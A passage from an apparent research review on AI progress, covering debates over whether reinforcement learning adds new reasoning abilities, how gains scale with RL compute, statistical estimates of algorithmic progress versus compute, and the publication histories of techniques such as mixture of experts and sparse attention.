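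Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 hard school mathematics problems that it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24. The same pattern appeared on programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing. The base model also already assigned high probability to the trained models' answers. Models that learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, solved more problems than their base models at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised then, made models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, but didn't add new ones.

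They tested fairly small open models after fairly short training. One of their coding models was trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, though steps vary in size. They left open whether more training would change the result. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve.

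*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also challenges the use of pass@256. Training too much on problems that a model already solves narrows the range of its answers, which can lower its average pass@256 even if it has learned to solve new problems. The researchers therefore tracked only the problems that the base model had failed, and a noticeable fraction became solvable during training. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's score on two benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it.

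Even this doesn't prove that the base model had no chance of solving those problems. If it solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it would still fail 256 times in a row about 77 per cent of the time. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so it would produce any solution given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues make the same point about random text, and consider only practical numbers of attempts. The disagreement is therefore about how rare a base model's correct solutions must be for training that makes them common to count as adding a new ability.

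Studies of models' internal workings have not settled the matter either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features, or patterns of activity, whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in training and clear by the end. It interprets them as reasoning behaviour that training built from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that training changed which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors. Both findings could be correct, since each study examined particular features.

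*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, concludes that the limit set by the base model depends on the model, the task and the length of training. Many of the conflicting results may arise because some base models already suited the test better than others. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with better pretraining, as measured by lower loss, scored higher after reinforcement learning, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. The relationship grew stronger with more reinforcement learning, so the extra training did not make up for a weaker base model.

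Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable matters less to a forecaster when tasks are long. If a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, raising its reliability per step from 90 to 99 per cent raises its chance of finishing from 0.5 to 61 per cent. Users would see a new ability even if the model could already do every step. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) states that reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible that earlier models could not do, however much computation they used when answering. It gives as examples many of the tasks used by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

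### How gains grow with reinforcement-learning compute

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance changes as developers extend this training. They described the share of correct answers, R, as

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, spending ten times C_mid gives 91 per cent of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points.

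Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and tested it on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Their training recipe had the highest performance ceiling of those they compared, at 0.61, though that number applies only to one model and one set of problems. A larger model has a higher ceiling, and according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024 and updated since, the larger model in the study surpassed the smaller one using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

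Most of the technical choices tested, such as the order of the problems and the way of scaling rewards, affected how fast a model approached its ceiling but hardly changed the ceiling. A few choices did raise it, including the rule for limiting updates and the use of more precise numbers to calculate the final layer's output. The more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Developers usually run one program to generate answers and another to adjust the weights, and small rounding differences between the two had been disrupting the training.

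Khatri and colleagues built their recipe by combining existing methods, so it counts as a known next step under the convention used here. But choosing the right combination required large experiments, because some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in long ones.

Later work casts doubt on how far such curves can be extended. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), from October, compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one,

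R = R₀ + b × log(C/C_ref),

in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, because an S-curve is nearly straight in the middle, and the plateau appears only late in training. They disagree about what happens next, since only the S-curve has a ceiling. In mathematics the curves predicted results reliably up to twice the compute used to fit them, and predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. The long run by Khatri and colleagues also tested a doubling. Neither study supports extrapolating by factors of ten, which is how fast developers have been increasing this kind of training.

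### Ord's argument that the scaling is inefficient

In November 2025 Ord, of the University of Oxford, argued that developers would soon be unable to afford such increases. He compared two charts from OpenAI's launch of o1. When the model used 100 times as much compute to answer, its AIME score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore raised the score about half as much, so going from 20 to 80 per cent would take four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute. The training chart for o3 fits this estimate, as the score rose from about 26 to 88 per cent when training compute increased 10,000-fold.

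Ord then extended the comparison to pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4, improves a model as much as a 1,000-fold increase in the compute used for answering. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as answering does, so its compute would have to grow a millionfold to match. Ord attributes this partly to how little a model learns from each answer. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while in reasoning training the model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information.

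Reinforcement learning was still a good use of compute at first because it made up so little of the total. If it starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 2 times that amount, and a third to 11. The third increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5 for the same gain as each of the first two. In an earlier essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord notes that OpenAI increased pretraining compute about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Ord estimates that developers have already increased reinforcement learning compute by a similar factor while at most doubling total training compute, which they cannot do again.

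How close a developer is to this point depends on the share of compute it spends on reinforcement learning, and companies publish little about that. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, compared with less than 4 per cent for R1-Zero six months earlier. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to equal shares but had not quite reached them. OpenAI also moved in this direction with GPT-5, which used less training compute in total than GPT-4.5. A September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes the drop to a focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

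Epoch AI had also expected a slowdown. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, it estimated that if reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the largest total training budgets within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as those budgets, about fourfold a year.

In February 2026, Epoch AI questioned the figure of 10,000. Ord had estimated his slopes from a few points on charts without absolute amounts of compute. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it still used little compute, and better recipes can change the slope. In one comparison by Khatri and colleagues, the new recipe improved more than twice as fast as DeepSeek's method, though the comparison used much less compute than OpenAI did.

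The cost of longer answers also falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Benchmarks may exaggerate this fall, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

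These replies leave much of Ord's argument unrefuted. Epoch AI agrees that extra compute is often better used for answering than for reinforcement learning, and that the training helps largely by making longer answers useful. Early on, a tenfold increase in this training cost almost nothing, and cheaper answers don't restore that. Better training methods could, but progress would then depend on improving the methods as well as on spending more.

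### What stayed the same

R1-Zero was made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base. It has the same architecture but gives about five times as many correct answers on AIME 2024. Such experiments show that developers can make large gains on problems with checkable answers without a new architecture. They don't show how much developers would have gained with a weaker base model or shorter answers.

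## Statistical studies that divide progress among compute, shared methods and company methods

Researchers can compare R1-Zero with its base model because DeepSeek published both, but no outsider can retrain GPT-4.5 with the methods of 2022. Outsiders therefore have to infer what drove progress among the leading models from statistical patterns in the scores of many released models. If two models used the same training compute and the newer one scores higher, something besides compute has improved.

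### Turning scores into an equation

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted the following equation to 809 models:

log-odds of the score = a + b × log₁₀(C) + date effect + developer effect + remainder.

C is a model's training compute. The score comes from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and is corrected for lucky guesses. The log-odds of a score y are ln(y/(1 − y)), which is 0 at 50 per cent and about 2.2 at 90 per cent. Using log-odds keeps the equation from predicting scores above 100 per cent. Regression finds the values of a, b and the effects that best match all the scores at once.

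| Term | Usual reading | What else it can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Scale | Methods that developers adopt as they build larger models |
| Date | Progress shared by the whole field | Better data, imitation of stronger models, tuning to the test |
| Developer | Private technique | Better data, stronger teacher models, engineering skill |
| Remainder | Features of one model | Specialisation, luck, errors in the data |

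The fitted b is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Dividing any other effect by b gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have the same effect. For example, models from the last nine months of the sample have log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first year, after allowing for compute and developer. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would need 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute.

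### Why models differ and why the best ones improved

The sample runs from October 2022 to March 2025 and consists mostly of open-weight models. Mertens and colleagues used Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing credit, to divide the variation in the models' scores among the terms. For example, if compute alone explained 40 per cent of the variation, date alone 30 per cent, and the two together 50 per cent, then entering compute first would credit 40 points to compute and 10 to date. Entering date first would credit 30 to date and 20 to compute. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives compute 30 and date 20. The factors overlap here because newer models tend to be larger. The rule splits that overlap equally, but it can't show which factor caused the higher scores.

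Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation, and company effects explain 14 to 18 per cent. Date explains less than either, partly because the sample covers only two and a half years. The remaining 47 per cent is specific to individual models.

The claim that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier comes from a separate calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the best-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided each model's score among the terms of the equation. Compute's share was 77 per cent for Llama 2 and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5. They also compared the smallest models from major developers that could reach a fixed, low score. The table gives the changes in log-odds for both comparisons.

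| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Features of the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

On these figures, extra compute could account for all of the improvement in the best model. The estimated gain from compute is larger than the actual gain because Llama 2 scored well above the equation's prediction for a Meta model of its size and date, while GPT-4.5 scored somewhat below the prediction for an OpenAI model of its size and date.

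Among small models, better methods made up for less compute. Nvidia's Minitron 4B used about one fiftieth as much compute as Google's Flan-UL2 and scored slightly higher. Shared and company methods contributed about equally to this gain. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining it. Its compute figure covers only about 100 billion tokens of training, so it appears to leave out the training of the larger model.

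The same problem applies to the largest company effects. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft and Nvidia use compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. Microsoft's Phi models learned from large amounts of generated text, and the estimate excludes the compute behind the models that wrote it. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the company effects are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence for private methods therefore comes mainly from companies that publish small models. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

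### Problems with the frontier figure

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5 or the amount of data it learned from. For 16 models, including GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as very uncertain. They put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 training operations, about 5,000 times as many as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released 19 months earlier. At the fivefold yearly growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the most compute-intensive models, compute would grow only about 13-fold in 19 months. The estimate for GPT-4.5 may be too high. Llama 2 is also too low a starting point for this comparison, because OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023.

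Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates, and compute still came out as the main cause of frontier progress. The best model in that version is DeepSeek V3, listed at 10^25.8 operations. That number fits a calculation that counts all 671 billion of its parameters for each of roughly 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so its actual training compute was about 18 times lower. The higher number attributes savings from mixture of experts to scale. With the corrected number and the same value of b, compute would account for about 0.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek V3, instead of 1.5. A full correction would require refitting the equation, but the repeated analysis doesn't support the main result.

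The result also depends on which models are used to estimate b. Among the larger half of major developers' models, b is only 0.47. With the coefficients for that group, compute contributes about 1.7 to the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, and shared and company methods together contribute about 1.5. These numbers are rough too, because the group has only 61 models. Compute may well have been the largest single cause of frontier progress in this period, but the data are too limited to estimate its share as precisely as 80 to 90 per cent.

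The estimate of shared progress is also unstable. The gain is 7.5-fold in the full sample, but the same conversion gives about 1.7-fold for the smaller half of the major developers' models and 51-fold for the larger half. In the full sample, all of the gain appears between the first period and the second, which began in October 2023. The third period shows no further gain, so these data can't establish a steady yearly rate.

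The study also describes a period before reasoning training was common, since its sample ends six months after OpenAI announced o1. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use when answering. When they included them, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

### The baseline for 2012 to 2023

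Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, had already applied a similar method to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured loss on standard texts instead of test scores, and had no term for the developer. In simplified form, their equation is

L = A/(N·gᵗ)^α + B/(D·hᵗ)^β,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the number of years since a starting date. A year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by g and the data by h.

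In the published version, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months. That is nearly a threefold gain each year, and the ends of the interval correspond to yearly gains of 64 times and 1.5 times.

The often-quoted 22,000-fold gain comes from extending this trend over nine years, from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and say they saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Small changes in the halving time also change the result greatly. A halving time of 7.5 months gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, while 6.1 months, the central estimate from their preferred equation, gives about 210,000-fold. A halving time of 22 months gives only 30-fold.

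Training compute grew an estimated millionfold or so over the same nine years. In a separate Shapley analysis, as Epoch AI summarises it, more compute and data account for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement, and better algorithms account for 5 to 40 per cent. "Algorithms" here includes better training text, because the equation can't separate the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text.

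The equation also limits how much progress can be attributed to the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimate its compute-equivalent gain at about 7, with an interval of 3 to 46, whereas Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their experiments to get 352. Ho and colleagues assumed that the transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size, so its estimated gain barely changes, from 6.6 at 10²² operations to 7.2 at 10²⁵. If the true advantage grows with scale, the rest is attributed to the passage of time or to compute.

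### Whitfill's objection

Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines what happens if better-funded developers, who train on more data, also have better methods. In that case, the regression attributes some of the gains from better methods to the extra data. This overstates the benefit of scaling, so a year's progress in methods seems equivalent to less scaling than it really was, and the estimate of that progress is too low.

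The regression can also err in the opposite direction, understating the benefit of scaling and making progress over time look too fast. This can happen if a company with better methods wins with a modest model and sees no reason to build a larger one, while a competitor uses more data to make up for weaker methods.

Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and data sizes in Ho and colleagues' collection. With true progress set at 45 per cent a year, the estimate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data size and quality of method was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much variation in developers' methods Whitfill assumed.

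Controlled experiments provide some evidence about which error is larger. They put the exponent β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Ho and colleagues calculate progress by dividing the date effect by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Correcting it would turn a halving time of 8 months into 6 years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the exponents could differ for many reasons. One possible reason is that Ho and colleagues' preferred equation omits the unavoidable loss, and this omission tends to lower the fitted exponents. They report that including it barely changes the halving time, so at least part of the ninefold gap may not affect the estimate of progress.

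The developer effects in Mertens and colleagues' equation address part of Whitfill's objection, because they allow some companies to be better than others throughout the sample. But each company's effect is fixed, so if OpenAI improves its methods whenever it builds a larger model, the equation can still attribute the resulting gains to compute.

### Why later estimates are so far apart

In a later Epoch AI review of the available estimates, Anson Ho called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of Ho's own paper. The review includes a 2025 study that Ho also led and another by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. It also includes a much higher figure from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed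 to match an existing model falls.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | about 3.5 | not given |
| Ho's 2025 study, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025, overall judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's best guess in his review | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The figure for Mertens and colleagues is their 7.5-fold gain spread over the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of their first and last periods. The last two rows include both judgement and calculation. Ho's best guess covers all training, including reasoning training.

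MIRI based its estimate on a series of capability levels. For each level, it found the models that set new records for reaching that level with the least compute, and drew a line through those records. The median slope was a 16-fold gain per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the effects of post-training, which Ho and colleagues' measure of loss excludes.

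MIRI is measuring catch-up progress, which can be much faster than progress at the frontier. With distillation, a developer can cheaply match an older leading model but not surpass the best model available to learn from. Forecasters can use catch-up estimates to predict how soon others will reproduce today's abilities cheaply, but the estimates are less useful for predicting how far the next leading model will advance.

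Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agrees that threefold is too low for catch-up progress, but he thinks MIRI's figure is too high, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to benchmarks. Another objection was that MIRI's result depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their ability and so were easy to beat. Leaving them out lowers the weighted average from about 60 to 44, still well above threefold.

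Fitting a line through a few record-setting models can also give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If compute efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve more than 200-million-fold in a year. One of MIRI's thresholds gives a 30,000-fold improvement per year.

The estimates also depend on the level of performance chosen for the comparison. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image recognition, found that switching from an easy threshold to a hard one could change the estimated pace about tenfold. An old method may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a modern score, so at a high threshold new methods appear to account for nearly all the improvement. Fitting one equation to every level avoids this choice, but *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic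 progress* (2024) points out that this requires a lot of data and relies on a specific scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

These estimates mostly agree that progress has been fast but disagree on how fast. In a comparison by Epoch AI that relies less on statistical modelling, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times per year. In the experiment that tested old and new recipes on both old and new data, the gain was only 1.57 times per year. That experiment used small models and excluded generated text and post-training, so it probably missed some of the largest recent gains. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill now jointly argue that the debate's data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise.

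### Counting the advances one by one

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) lists the known advances and adds up how much each might have contributed, rather than fitting an equation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says he has no experience of training language models. He concludes that core learning algorithms have improved perhaps tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and training data.

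He attributes a factor of 2 or 3 to mixture of experts and less than 1.5 to the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested. He guesses another factor of 2 for techniques they didn't cover, which brings the product to roughly 10. He separately counts progress in handling longer texts, running chips more efficiently, improving data, and developing new forms of training such as reinforcement learning. He therefore argues that core algorithms improved slowly, which is compatible with much faster improvement in models as a whole.

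As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, whereas OpenAI spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), more efficient use of the chips (2.5) and better data (8). These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total. Only algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, and their combined factor of 40 is equivalent to about 1.7 a year. That is close to the result of the crossing experiment, which also used small models.

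Byrnes thinks the 8-month halving time is mostly an effect of the method. He argues that because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, the regression could show better algorithms even if developers had only made their transformers larger since 2018. A commenter on his essay objects that the data include many models of different sizes and dates, so the regression should show no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. The objection is sound in principle, but the commenter also notes that compute and date are so closely correlated that the results are very noisy. Ho and colleagues also fitted a single pair of exponents to transformers and older designs, so their estimate could contain the error Byrnes describes.

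The strongest objection to Byrnes's factor of 10 is that the list is incomplete. One commenter counted more than 40 innovations and named many that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including latent attention, finer-grained experts and better ways of balancing their load. The commenter estimated that Muon, a recent optimizer, gave a gain of about 2 by itself. One of the researchers on Gundlach's team replied that they had only tried to explain progress up to 2023, and that they considered several later innovations important. In response to such comments, Byrnes raised his estimate to 10 from an earlier range of 3 to 5. Since one round of comments doubled or tripled his estimate, it could easily rise again, although in experiments on the transformer's refinements, gains from separate techniques often overlapped.

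Other commenters argued that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments were too small to detect techniques that help mainly in large models. Byrnes accepts that the group's accounting probably contains minor errors, but the commenters argued that the errors could be large. This is a serious weakness, because Byrnes relies on those experiments for most of his total.

A third dispute is about what to count in the total. Reinforcement learning lets a smaller model match a larger one on many tests, so one commenter wanted to count it as a gain in efficiency. Byrnes leaves it out because he is assessing claims about pretraining. If we include reinforcement learning and generated data, the total for test performance could be far above 10.

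Byrnes also doubts a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic improvements amounted to a gain of about fourfold a year. If adding chips to a cluster lowers the share of their capacity in use from 60 to 40 per cent, and engineers then restore it to 60, the company could record a 1.5-fold software improvement. But anyone who had already counted the new chips at full efficiency would be counting the same gain twice. Published figures for large training runs fit this account, since utilisation has stayed between about 30 and 55 per cent since 2019. However, Amodei was guessing at the current rate, so his number doesn't have to hold for the whole period since 2018.

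### What the equations cannot separate

Even with perfect data, the date effect would combine known next steps with novel ideas. Later models would score higher for the same compute if every developer adopted a filtering method from an old paper, or if someone invented a new method that spread through the field within months. The regression would show the same date effect in both cases. A developer effect is equally ambiguous, since a company's lead can come from a secret invention or from applying published techniques more carefully.

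Compute can also receive credit for a method that works best at large scale. Suppose that a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of kC^γ, which grows with compute when γ is positive. Effective compute is then kC^(1+γ), and the part of the equation that depends on it becomes

b·log k + b(1 + γ)·log C.

Only the constant k can appear as a date or developer effect, while γ adds to the apparent benefit of compute. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted exponents give a γ of about 0.33 for the transformer compared with the LSTM. About a quarter of the apparent benefit of compute (0.33/1.33) would then depend on having the newer design.

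Multi-query attention, in which all query heads share one set of keys and values, is a smaller example. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, it helps little in small models but became crucial in larger ones, where memory is scarcer. A regression over large models could attribute that benefit to their size instead of to the method.

Mertens and colleagues looked for this effect by allowing b to change over time. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the rise was smaller than its standard error, so the test can't rule out a substantial effect. It also can't detect any effect of designs that everyone had adopted before the sample began.

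Some designs have an advantage that grows with compute. Forethought considers their influence only weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress into the future. Even so, a high share for compute doesn't mean that developers could have done without new ideas, because an idea from 2017 may help make today's compute effective. To divide the 7.5-fold gain in shared methods into known steps and new ideas, researchers would have to record which techniques each of the 809 models used and when each technique was first published, but developers of closed models don't disclose enough for that.

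## Histories of the techniques behind recent gains

The statistical studies don't include the dates when techniques were published, but these are often easy to find for individual techniques. The dates show how long an idea had been public before a prominent model used it, and therefore whether a forecaster could have named it in advance.

### From first publication to prominent models

Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* dates the mixture-of-experts algorithm to twenty years before IBM's Watson used a variant of it to win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The modern form dates from 2017. The first mixture-of-experts model in the inventory by Tan and colleagues is Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023.

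Linear attention came out in June 2020. The delta rule, the correction step behind DeltaNet, followed in February 2021. Gated DeltaNet appeared in December 2024, and Alibaba used it nine months later in Qwen3-Next.

Sparse attention began in 2019 with fixed patterns that determined which earlier tokens a model could read. In February 2025 DeepSeek researchers and university co-authors published *Native Sparse Attention*, which describes a model that learns during training which tokens to read. DeepSeek released a different selection method later that year. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the new method was the only change to the previous model's architecture, and the company added it by continuing that model's training.

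Reasoning training combines several older ideas, most of which Davidson and colleagues had surveyed in December 2023, nine months before OpenAI announced o1. In 2021, one team had models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering, and another trained a model to judge which of many solutions was right. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gives models a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, followed in 2022. On two sets of mathematics problems, it helped a 62-billion-parameter Google model more than enlarging the model to 540 billion parameters did. In the same year, researchers had models write and solve programming puzzles, ran the code to check the solutions, and fine-tuned the models on the correct solutions. In 2023, another team collected human judgements of 800,000 individual reasoning steps to train a better checker.

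The table shows two lags for each technique, one from an early form and one from the closest published precursor.

| Technique | Early form | Closest precursor | First prominent model | Lags | Grade of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | 32 years; 6 to 7 years | Adoption |
| Linear attention with the delta rule | February 2021 | December 2024 | Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | 4 years 7 months; 9 months | Adoption |
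| Sparse attention | April 2019 | February 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 6 years 8 months; 10 months | Adoption, with a new selection method |
| Reasoning training | 2021 | 2022 | o1, September 2024 | About 3 years; about 2 years | Adoption and scaling |

The grades are based on what outsiders could know. OpenAI has not published its recipe for o1, which may include the company's own inventions. The sparse-attention lags are slightly too long, because DeepSeek had already released an experimental model with the same architecture as V3.2.

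A forecaster writing one year before each release could have named all four general approaches. The mixture-of-experts method was already public. The main ingredients of reasoning training were also public, but nobody had published a demonstration of what they could do together in a large run. The versions of linear and sparse attention that companies later used had not yet been published. Three years before each release, only mixture of experts was available in nearly its final form.

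Some of the published advances also did not lead to R1. In 2023, checking each step of a model's reasoning looked like a natural improvement, but DeepSeek did not grade individual steps when it trained R1-Zero. A history that works backwards from R1 can easily make progress look more direct than it was.

These four techniques were also likely to show long lags because all of them have well-known ancestors. Some other parts of current models had shorter lags. Grouped-query attention appeared in a paper in May 2023, and Meta used it in the larger versions of Llama 2 two months later. DeepSeek introduced latent attention in the paper on DeepSeek-V2, the first model to use it, so outsiders had no warning. Latent attention counts as an invention under the convention used here, and it has since spread to models from several other companies.

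### How quickly rivals repeat a step

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of its speculative figure for o1, and notes that several other laboratories also produced reasoning models within months. It also gives an older example, in which a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

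Matching a technique is easier than matching a product. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think open models took until the summer of 2026, about a year and a half after R1, to become capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that customers pay for.

*GLM-5* (2026), published two months after the DeepSeek-V3.2 paper, describes how Z.ai copied DeepSeek's sparse attention into its own model. DeepSeek had adapted its model with 943.7 billion tokens of further training. Z.ai used 20 billion, about 2 per cent as many, after a short stage that trained only the component that selects tokens. On tests with 128,000-token texts, the converted model scored 6.3 points higher than the original on one question-answering set and 3.3 points lower on another.

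Z.ai also tested alternatives before settling on this design. It replaced half the attention layers in a 9-billion-parameter model and trained each version on another 190 billion tokens. On a long-text test called RULER, the original scored 75.3 at 128,000 tokens, while the version with Gated DeltaNet scored 64.0 and the version with alternating sliding windows scored 44.9. Sparse attention, tested on a different model, came within 0.4 points of the original.

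Z.ai concluded that sparse attention loses nothing "by construction", but its own mixed results on question answering don't fully support this. The comparison also favours methods that are easy to add to a model that has already been trained. Olmo Hybrid, trained with recurrent layers from the start, handled long texts better than the transformer it was compared with.

Other researchers soon repeated and extended the method. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) describes fitting the selection component to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters without changing their existing weights. The component still compares every token with all earlier ones in every layer, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. *IndexCache* (2026) reduces that computation by reusing one layer's selections in other layers. It came out in March, and Z.ai used it in GLM-5.2 by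 June. Meituan's *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) addresses the same bottleneck.

For models as a whole, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. The lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

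These lags depend on more than how quickly developers copy techniques. Distillation can also give a developer some of a stronger model's ability. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, compared with 79.8 for R1, and Epoch AI estimates that this kind of training can work with only about 4 billion tokens. Open-weight developers have less compute too, so they might trail even if they knew every method their competitors used.

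Quick imitation helps explain why models share so many parts, but it is much less informative about whether anyone could have predicted those parts. Before o1, a company had to decide which of many published ideas deserved an expensive trial. Once o1 showed that one of them worked, competitors could concentrate on it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once someone had shown it was possible.

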